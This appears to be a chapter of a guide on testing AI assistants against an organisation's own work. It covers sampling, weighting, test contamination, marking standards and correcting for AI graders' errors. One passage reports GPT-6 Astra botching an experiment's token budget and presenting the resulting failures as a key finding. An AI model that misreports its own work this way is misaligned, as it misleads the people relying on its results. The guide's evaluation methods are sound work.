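A survey can also mislead because of who responds. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied. If satisfied users are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, 75% of the replies will be favourable. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to reply, only 43% will be. Nobody can tell from the replies alone which group was more likely to respond. A larger survey with the same response rates would reduce random error but not this bias.

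In METR's May survey, about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) received 1,716 responses from users in a trial of 3,549 staff, or about half the participants. At the Department for Business and Trade, the response rate was 32%, so the 72% of respondents who were satisfied make up about 23% of licence holders. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries but held about 70% of the licences. The department compared respondents with the wider staff and found that volunteers were no more satisfied than people who had received a licence at random. This suggests that the extra volunteers did not raise the satisfaction figure, but such checks can't rule out the effect of differences that the department didn't record.

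Users who give up on a system also drop out of later ratings of it. Someone who found Copilot useless for spreadsheets in October would probably not have recorded any spreadsheet work in a November diary. This can also reduce complaints, because the people who notice the most errors have the most reason to stop using the system.

Suppose that 100 caseworkers handle equal numbers of letters. Thirty careful ones notice 60% of errors and the other seventy notice 10%, so together they notice 25%. If 12% of drafts contain an error, the caseworkers complain about 3% of drafts. If twenty of the careful caseworkers go back to writing their own letters, the remaining users notice about 16% of errors, and complaints fall to 2% of drafts. A manager looking at a chart of complaints would think the assistant had improved. The office should send its survey to everyone who ever had access, and ask those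 who stopped using the assistant why.

METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because the people most enthusiastic about AI stayed away. Whether a sample is biased in a system's favor depends on what people have to give up to take part.

### What users can contribute

Users do have one great advantage over testers, because together they see every case the assistant handles. Suppose the assistant mishandles a rare type of letter, such as a claim by someone who has just left the armed forces, and that one letter in 2,000 is of this type. A test on 200 random letters would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. A month of 10,000 letters would include about five on average. If caseworkers noticed and reported 30% of the resulting errors, there would be a 78% chance of at least one report that month. Users also come across combinations of circumstances that no tester would have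 thought to include.

The quality of their reports depends on what the office asks them to do. Fox and colleagues describe a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) in which physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues' audit found omissions in 15.4% of its notes. The figures may be close by coincidence, since the consultations differed and the products may have too, but they suggest that experts can find many errors when they examine one output at a time and know what to look for. Physicians need to do much less to answer a question at the end of a pilot about whether the notes were generally accurate.

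The benefits office could ask caseworkers to check each draft against the case file and the regulation, and record whether it was wrong and how. Buttons for "wrong entitlement" and "missing duty" would be more useful than a star rating. Edits are an unreliable measure of errors, because people also edit for taste. In the Copilot diaries, many users mentioned changing American spellings or adjusting the tone, and several had corrected false information. Reviewing a sample of letters that nobody complained about would help the office estimate how many errors its caseworkers miss.

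A confirmed error report is firm evidence about that letter, even if few users noticed the error. The office can add the letter to a list of cases to rerun after each update. But it should not use that list to estimate the error rate, because the list includes only letters the assistant got wrong.

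## Choosing test cases from the deployer's own work

An own-case test uses cases sampled from the deployer's work, and graders mark the outputs against the deployer's requirements. To estimate how often the assistant will be wrong, the benefits office needs letters chosen without regard to how well the assistant handles them, which it can get by drawing at random from its own mail.

### Why the source of the cases matters

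Call the benchmark's population of questions $Q$ and the office's mail $P$. The benchmark gives an observed error rate, $\hat{R}_Q$, and the office wants $R_P$, the expected error rate on its letters. The difference between them has two parts:

$$\hat{R}_Q - R_P = (\hat{R}_Q - R_Q) + (R_Q - R_P).$$

The first bracket depends on which questions were sampled. It tends to shrink as the number of questions grows, and statistical methods can bound its likely size. The second bracket is the difference between the two kinds of work. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't change it, and nobody can work out its size from the benchmark results. If the office samples from its target population, $Q$ and $P$ are the same and the second bracket is zero, so the argument requires only generalisation and not extrapolation.

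The office still has to assume that it drew the letters at random from the mail the assistant will handle, but this assumption is about its own procedure, which it can write down and ask someone else to check.

A random sample of another organisation's work doesn't have this advantage. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, require evidence to hold for the people, circumstances, period and workflow of the intended use. They also warn that randomly dividing one dataset into training and test parts can leave the same quirks in both. Suppose a vendor trained its assistant on another benefits office's correspondence and tested it on a held-out portion. The result could be accurate for that office, where everyone fills in a web form that asks for hours and income, but far too optimistic for an office that gets handwritten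 letters.

### How far results on real work can differ from general scores

Epoch AI, which publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, has also tested models on its own work, first in *How close is AI to taking my job*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version, in which Epoch graded the outputs against the criteria it would apply to an employee. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. The test used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

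In that test, in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the criteria. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again nearly tied on the index but scored 82% and 65% on Epoch's own tasks. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

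The index therefore predicted Epoch's own results well in October but poorly in November, and nobody could have told from the index alone when it would be reliable. A single index can hide differences in what models are good at. Lee found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

The 17-point gap is imprecise because the set has only 11 tasks, and differences of about 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce it. Epoch also chose the tasks by hand, and removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that models can already do makes sense for tracking progress, but it leaves a set harder than the organisation's work as a whole.

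The 65% figure is also not the share of tasks done correctly. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they can process) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

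Voting rules are a good example of local knowledge. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change with every election. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services before the midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test, and the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

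In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. No one would have expected that result from Epoch's index, where Anthropic's best models are at or near the top.

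*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

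Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Researchers who ran an earlier test through developer interfaces acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. The questions also only approximate what voters ask a chatbot, since people may phrase things differently in a search box.

Chatbots looked much better on other political questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states and did better than search engines. Someone who had seen only that result might well have trusted a chatbot to give the correct registration deadline.

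Hospitals have dealt with this problem the longest. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

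Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, it missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version.

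Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

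| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Alert score needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

This time the results were consistent with the developer's figures. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. The second version also beat the first at every site. But a hospital couldn't have predicted its false alarms from another's results. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Michigan would also have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's alert threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally.

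On Epic's recommendation, the researchers excluded from these figures patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. That removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as misses lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis cases the model will catch has to include these patients, though it may be unfair to expect a warning about someone who arrives already ill.

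### Drawing the sample

The office first has to decide what counts as one case. A claimant may write three times about one problem, and a single letter may ask about two benefits. If the assistant will draft one reply to each letter, the natural unit is the letter with its attachments and the claimant's case file.

The file has to be in the state it was in when the letter arrived. The file for a letter from March may now contain the caseworker's reply, which an assistant could copy. Epic's first model had a related weakness because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and a patient on antibiotics often has a doctor who already suspects an infection. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere.

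The office then lists every route by which letters arrive, such as the web form, email, scanned post and other departments. Web forms are the easiest to export, but a sample of those alone would miss claimants who find forms difficult. To check that the list is complete, staff can compare the number of letters from the listed routes with the number in the mail log. They should also check that it includes every language claimants write in. In Gardner's test, 32% of the answers to Spanish questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

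A computer can then pick letters at random from recent months. A full year would cover seasonal peaks, but the older letters may concern rules that have since changed, so the office has to compromise on how far back to go.

Any letter the computer picks stays in the sample, even if it is barely legible or lacks an essential fact, because the assistant will receive letters like that too. Suppose that 8% of letters lack an essential fact, and that the assistant gets 25% of those wrong but only 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 3.8%. If staff replaced the incomplete letters with complete ones, they would measure an error rate of only 2%.

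### Rare and costly cases

A simple random sample of 400 letters would contain about 40 complex ones, which is too few to say much about them. The office can instead divide its mail into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and choose how many letters to draw from each. It can draw more from rare kinds of letters and from those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as letters about stopping a payment.

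The sample then no longer has the same mix as the mail, so the office has to weight the results:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{e}_h.$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the target population in stratum $h$, and $\hat{e}_h$ is the share of sampled cases in that stratum that the system got wrong.

Suppose the office tests 200 routine letters and 200 complex ones, and the assistant gets 2 of the routine letters and 40 of the complex ones wrong. The error rates are 1% and 20%. Since 90% of the mail is routine, the estimate for the whole is

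$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029,$$

or 2.9%. Without the weights, the office would divide 42 errors by 400 letters and get 10.5%. It would expect 1,050 wrong drafts a month instead of 290, and might reject an assistant that it would otherwise have accepted. The separate rates are worth reporting too, because about 200 of the 290 wrong drafts would come from the complex tenth of the mail.

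The weights have to come from the mail as a whole. If complex letters actually made up 15% of it, the error rate would be about 3.9%. The office therefore needs a way to classify every letter, such as a label that a clerk adds when it arrives. The clerk will sometimes mislabel a complex letter as routine. This blurs the difference between the two strata, but it doesn't bias the overall estimate as long as the office uses the same labels to draw the sample and to calculate the weights.

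Some kinds of letter are so rare that even this approach won't find many of them in a few months of mail. If one letter in 2,000 comes from someone who has just left the armed forces, a year's mail contains about 60, and the office could use them all as test cases if it could find them. But a search for "army" or "navy" will miss a claimant who writes only that she "came out in June", and the letters it does find may be the clearest ones.

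### Keeping the cases unseen

Vendors often use a customer's past letters to configure an assistant. They may base its instructions on the letters, include some as examples, or build a library of earlier replies for the assistant to search. The office can't use those letters as test cases, for the same reason that contamination undermines public benchmarks. But removing them afterwards can distort the sample. If the vendor asked for the hardest letters, the ones left over will be easier than the mail as a whole. The office can avoid this by drawing the test set first and giving the vendor letters only from the remainder.

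It also has to remove the real replies to the test letters from any library that the assistant searches. Similar letters and their replies can stay, because removing them would make the test harder than real use. Many claimants may copy the same template from an advice charity, and in real use the assistant will be able to look up how caseworkers answered earlier copies.

As with scripted scenarios, the vendor should not see the test letters in advance, because its engineers could adjust the assistant to them. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could read the letters as soon as the test starts, so the office should have the vendor freeze the configuration beforehand and then submit all the letters in one session. If the vendor changes the assistant in response to the results, the next test needs new letters, so it's sensible to draw two or three sets at the start and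 keep the spares locked away.

Vendors do need to know what kind of work to expect, and the office can give every bidder the same practice letters. In *Rating the offered AI systems*, the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) suggests that buyers test systems on their own data when comparing offers, and reminds them that procurement rules require equal treatment. If one supplier has already tested its system fully with the organisation, the others may need the same knowledge and a similar opportunity before the organisation awards the contract. The directorate warns that this can take a long time.

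Claimants' letters contain names, incomes and illnesses, so the office needs a legal basis for using them in a test. Ideally, the assistant would run inside the office's own network. Otherwise, the contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the letters or training on them.

Removing personal details reduces the risk, but it can change the task. Replacing names and addresses consistently is usually harmless. But a claimant's age, working hours and the date she moved in with her partner may determine what she is entitled to, and shifting all the dates by a few months could put her case under a different year's rules.

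### Testing the whole system

The Australian government's standard for AI calls for testing the whole system. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, an agency that buys a system may have to install it and connect it to the agency's own environment before formal testing can start. For the benefits office, the whole system includes the model, its settings, the vendor's instructions, the regulations the assistant looks up, the case files and the caseworker who checks the draft. Even an excellent model will give a claimant the wrong earnings limit if the search returns last year's regulation.

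For each case, the office should mark both the draft and the letter that the caseworker is ready to send. If 2.9% of drafts are wrong and caseworkers correct 60% of the errors, about 1.2% of letters will go out wrong. The real figure could be higher, because caseworkers may also add mistakes to correct drafts. Marking the final letters accounts for both the corrections and the new mistakes.

This works only if caseworkers behave as they normally do. They will probably check more carefully if they know they are being tested, or if they have twenty letters on a quiet afternoon rather than eighty on a Monday morning. The office could mix test letters into the ordinary queue and intercept the replies before they go out. It should tell staff that it does this, but not which letters are tests.

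### Future letters, new services and invented cases

The office is using letters it has already received to estimate how the system will handle future ones, so it still has to make a small extrapolation. This is usually much easier to defend than extrapolating from exam questions to letters, and the office can look for signs of trouble by comparing error rates on the oldest and newest letters in the sample.

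If only the mix of letters changes, the office can recalculate the overall error rate. If complex letters made up 20% of the mail, the same error rates of 1% and 20% would give 4.8% overall. The mix may also stay about the same. At all four of Wong and colleagues' health systems, sepsis was about as common after the new model arrived as before. Recalculating doesn't help with entirely new kinds of questions, such as those about a benefit parliament has just created. The office will notice some changes only if it keeps checking after acceptance.

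A new service has no past letters to sample. For the first month, the office can have the assistant draft replies to real letters while caseworkers write and send their own. By the end of the month, the office would have real cases to sample, and no claimant would have received an untested draft. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied did something similar with Epic's old model, which kept calculating scores in the background after the new one had taken over the alerts.

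If the office has to sign the contract before it can run such a trial, it can include a clause, as Helsedirektoratet suggests, that lets it withdraw if the system doesn't perform as expected on the office's own data. In the meantime, it could also test the system on letters borrowed from a neighbouring office, but it would then have to explain why it expects its own mail to be similar.

The office could also invent cases, but invented letters, like scripted scenarios, tend to be tidier than real ones, and a caseworker is unlikely to think of a misunderstanding she has never come across. Gardner's researchers partly avoided this problem by using questions the public had typed into Google, although autocomplete favours common questions. The office could ask welfare advisers to write some of the letters, or take real letters and change one fact in each.

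Even well-written invented cases can't provide an error rate, because the formula weights cases by how often they arrive, and nobody knows that for invented letters. They are more useful for finding failures. The office can write letters about a rule that takes effect next month, or about a combination of circumstances missing from its records. It should report these results separately from those on sampled letters. If the assistant wrongly tells an invented widow that she has no entitlement, the office has a fault to investigate, even though the 2.9% stays the same.

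## Deciding whether each output is right

The 2.9% error rate in the previous section's example depends on somebody being able to decide whether each draft was right. Judging the drafts can be the most expensive part of a test, and two careful teams can report very different error rates for the same drafts.

### The oracle problem

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides if an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. To check its answer of "no" for 1900, the tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. That is easy to look up, but for most programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of effort. This is the oracle problem. In the worst case, according to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*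 (2026), the only way to check an output is to redo the system's work. To check a draft for a claimant with income from two countries, for example, an expert has to work out the claimant's entitlement.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. The benefits office might cite a regulation, an expert's answer or an earlier decision. If an AI model judges the draft from its general knowledge, the office can cite nothing that a claimant or vendor could inspect. Just over half of the studies in the review used oracles that work without a specification.

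### Where the right answers can come from

Records of known outcomes are the easiest to obtain, because the office already has its caseworkers' replies to past letters and, for a few claims, a tribunal's ruling. A ruling is strong evidence, but only disputed claims reach a tribunal, and ordinary replies contain mistakes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of medical scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers. Every note differed from its consultation transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave things out. Even so, an office that treats old replies as the correct answers will sometimes mark a correct draft wrong because a caseworker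 made a mistake.

Experts can instead write fresh answers, which takes about as long as replying to the letters. They should do this before they see the assistant's drafts, because seeing an answer pulls people towards it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, reports this effect in examiners who see an earlier grade. Grading against a single expert answer can also penalise a correct reply that takes a different approach.

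Written criteria allow for such differences. For the letter about part-time earnings, they might require that the reply say the claimant keeps her allowance, tell her to report her wages, and give no wrong deadline. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. Markers also agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales. But criteria take time to write. Each item in one Chinese legal benchmark took about three hours of expert time, though a routine benefits letter should need much less.

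The criteria also have to specify which errors make the whole reply wrong. In a Polish study, an AI grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examining committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Once someone has written an automated check, it costs almost nothing to run on each letter. A program can confirm that a cited regulation is in force, and the office's older software can supply the right answer on the sixteen-hour rule. Some checks don't need a known right answer. If changing a claimant's name changes her entitlement, at least one of the two drafts is wrong. But these checks cover only part of a letter, and they can be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited benchmark tests.

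The assistant's drafts vary, so the office may want to mark several for each letter. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) recommends combining verdicts from repeated runs, for instance by majority vote. But each claimant gets a reply based on one draft, so a majority vote would make this assistant look more accurate than it is. The office should use the average error rate over the runs instead.

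### Two markers and an adjudicator

Even experts with the same materials disagree. Nagl cites a study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German law scripts. The markers had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Similarly, in METR's study of code reviews, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once accepted.

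The usual remedy is to have two people mark each draft independently and a third settle disagreements. This more than doubles the cost, so an office might do it for only part of the sample. Markers should not know who wrote each draft. If the office mixes in some of its caseworkers' letters, it will also learn how often people fail the same standard.

The percentage of drafts on which markers agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each marker rejects 12 of 400 drafts, and 8 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the drafts. But two people who each rejected 3% at random would agree on 94%, because both would pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

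$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In this example it is about 0.66. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for marking used to decide whether to deploy a system, based on a related statistic that gives almost the same value here. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but a low value is a reason to clarify the criteria before marking the rest. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

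### An audit of three medical scribes

Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes shows how much work it takes to establish what counts as an error. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial products. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes.

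An AI model searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for a particular kind of fault, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. If they disagreed, a third model decided. After this review, 618 candidates remained.

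At least one of these verified failures appeared in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In another, the scribe replaced the patient's name, which was inaudible on the recording, with "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the products had access to a patient record, which might have prevented invented names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of failure, the rate was 24.8%.

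The rate is based on notes rather than findings because several findings often described the same mistake. By one grouping, the 618 findings came from about 265 distinct errors. The rate depends on the mix of consultations, since it ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sources.

Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which candidates had passed review. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12, which suggests that the review let few false alarms through. The clinicians also judged that all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rated important but then rejected were real errors. They therefore accepted 45 of 46 items overall. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this result can't show whether nearly all the findings were real or whether clinicians tend to accept whatever they are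 asked to check. A benefits office could guard against that tendency by mixing in drafts it knows to be correct.

### How the review instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their count depended on the standard of review. They had the stricter of the two models review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, a second time, using the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep any finding, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

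| Who reviewed, and how | Candidates upheld | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to be lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new, lenient instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The model changed its verdict from "refuted" to "upheld" on 902 candidates and never the other way. The kinds of error it upheld most often stayed roughly the same, except for text under the wrong heading. The strict panel upheld only 4.3% of those candidates, one of its lowest rates, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

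Fox and colleagues don't regard either result as the true rate. A vendor could truthfully report failures in 28% or 97% of these notes, and two vendors' figures might differ only because their reviewers had different instructions. Anyone quoting an error rate therefore has to include the marking standard, including the criteria, who applied them and how they handled doubtful cases. If the benefits office tests two assistants, the same markers should apply the same criteria to both.

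### Why omissions are harder to mark

Omissions are harder to judge than false statements because the marker has no words to check against the case file and must also decide whether the reply needed to mention the missing fact. In the scribe audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of those about omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A stricter marker might have counted some of those as errors, since a doctor may read only the section where the fact belongs.

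In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI graders can detect omissions. They took notes they had checked and repaired, and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight AI grader designs then had to tell each flawed copy from the intact note, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They scored 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

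In practice, a grader sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, which is hardly better than chance. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times did not make any design usable. These graders used one GPT model with little room to reason. A Gemini model with one of the same prompts caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was much better at finding false statements.

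Results improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both needed new thresholds for notes from real products.

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as false statements. The benefits office's rules state much of what a reply must contain, so its criteria can replace "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the reply tell her to report her wages?", which both people and AI graders can check against the text.

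### How well AI graders agree with experts

An AI grader could mark a month's 10,000 drafts for far less than caseworkers would cost. It is most accurate when it is given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers provided. On average, 96.5% of the models' verdicts were right. For most items, though, the researchers treated the graders' near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so they could have missed errors that the graders shared.

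Graders with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistake. The share of a grader's mistakes that came from passing wrong answers varied by up to 56 percentage points from one model to another. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It passed 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. If it made mistakes at the same rates on the office's drafts, it would flag about 17% of them when only 2.9% were wrong.

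Agreement with experts is harder to interpret when the experts disagree. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.57 between the experts. The exception was soundness, the quality closest to correctness, on which the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias, so, as Nagl points out, it can be perfect even if every mark is three points too high.

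A grader may also do well on one kind of text and badly on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, one AI grader qualified as a stand-in for an expert on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones, which are the kind a benefits office would need it to mark.

The grader needs the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) scored graders on a measure that combines how many errors they find with how many of their flags are right. Claude Opus scored 0.22 without the source text and 0.48 with it. A Gemini model with the source text scored 0.34. The benefits office should therefore give its grader the case file and the regulations as well as the draft.

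A second AI grader can make the same mistakes as the first, so it is not an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases where one automated grader was confident and wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on those cases.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the office knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall rate. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the grader flags, and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of correct drafts that it flags. With a true error rate of $e$, the share of drafts flagged is

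$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f,$$

the same equation as for user complaints. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{r - f}{d - f},$$

or, in words,

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose the grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of good drafts. With a true error rate of 2.9%, it would flag $0.029 \times 0.90 + 0.971 \times 0.04 \approx 0.065$, or 6.5% of drafts, and about 60% of those flags would be false alarms. The correction gives $(0.065 - 0.04)/(0.90 - 0.04) \approx 0.029$, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for accuracy, which goes back to a 1978 method for correcting estimates of how common a disease is.

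To estimate $d$ and $f$, experts mark a subset of drafts by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the grader flags 45 of 50 drafts that the experts found wrong and 8 of 200 that they found right, the estimates are 90% for $d$ and 4% for $f$. But a random sample of 200 drafts would contain only about six wrong ones. The office could make more wrong drafts by changing a number or reversing a statement in correct ones, and *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* notes that the correct verdict on such drafts is known in advance. But planted errors may be easier to catch than the assistant's own, which would make the estimate of $d$ too high.

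The uncertainty in both estimates carries over to the corrected rate. If the grader marks $n$ drafts, and the hand-marked subset has $m_w$ wrong drafts and $m_c$ correct ones, the approximate variance from Lee and colleagues, rewritten for error rates, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat e) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + e^2\,\dfrac{d(1-d)}{m_w} + (1-e)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_c}}{(d-f)^2}.$$

With 10,000 graded drafts and the hand-marked subset above, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to about 6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which is estimated from only eight mistakes. Hand-marking 250 random drafts and ignoring the grader would give a smaller margin, about 2.1 points. When errors are rare, even a fairly good AI grader may add little to the estimate unless the hand-marked subset is large.

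The correction can give impossible results when the hand-marked subset is very small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates was based on only three hand-marked items for one dataset, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

The grader's rates can also differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that $d-f$ for the same grader was 0.18 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison, applying a single set of rates to two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. An office comparing two vendors therefore needs a hand-marked subset of each vendor's drafts.

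The office can often make better use of an AI grader by having it sort drafts for experts. The experts mark every draft the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. The office then treats the two groups as strata and combines their error rates with the weighting formula from the previous section. This doesn't require estimates of $d$ or $f$, and a poor grader only makes the result less precise.

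### Severity and disputed answers

A wrong entitlement does more harm than a misspelt street name, so markers should grade each error's severity as well. The office might call an error serious if it could change what a claimant receives or does, and minor if it would have no practical effect. These definitions should be written down. Fox and colleagues found low agreement (a kappa of 0.18) between two AI models that graded the importance of medical details without written definitions. Another pair of models, given written definitions, reached a kappa of 0.66 on a different set of details. Two clinicians who used the definitions gave the same grade as the AI graders on 25 of 32 items and were never more than one grade away. The office can then report a separate error rate for each grade, which it will need to set acceptance limits.

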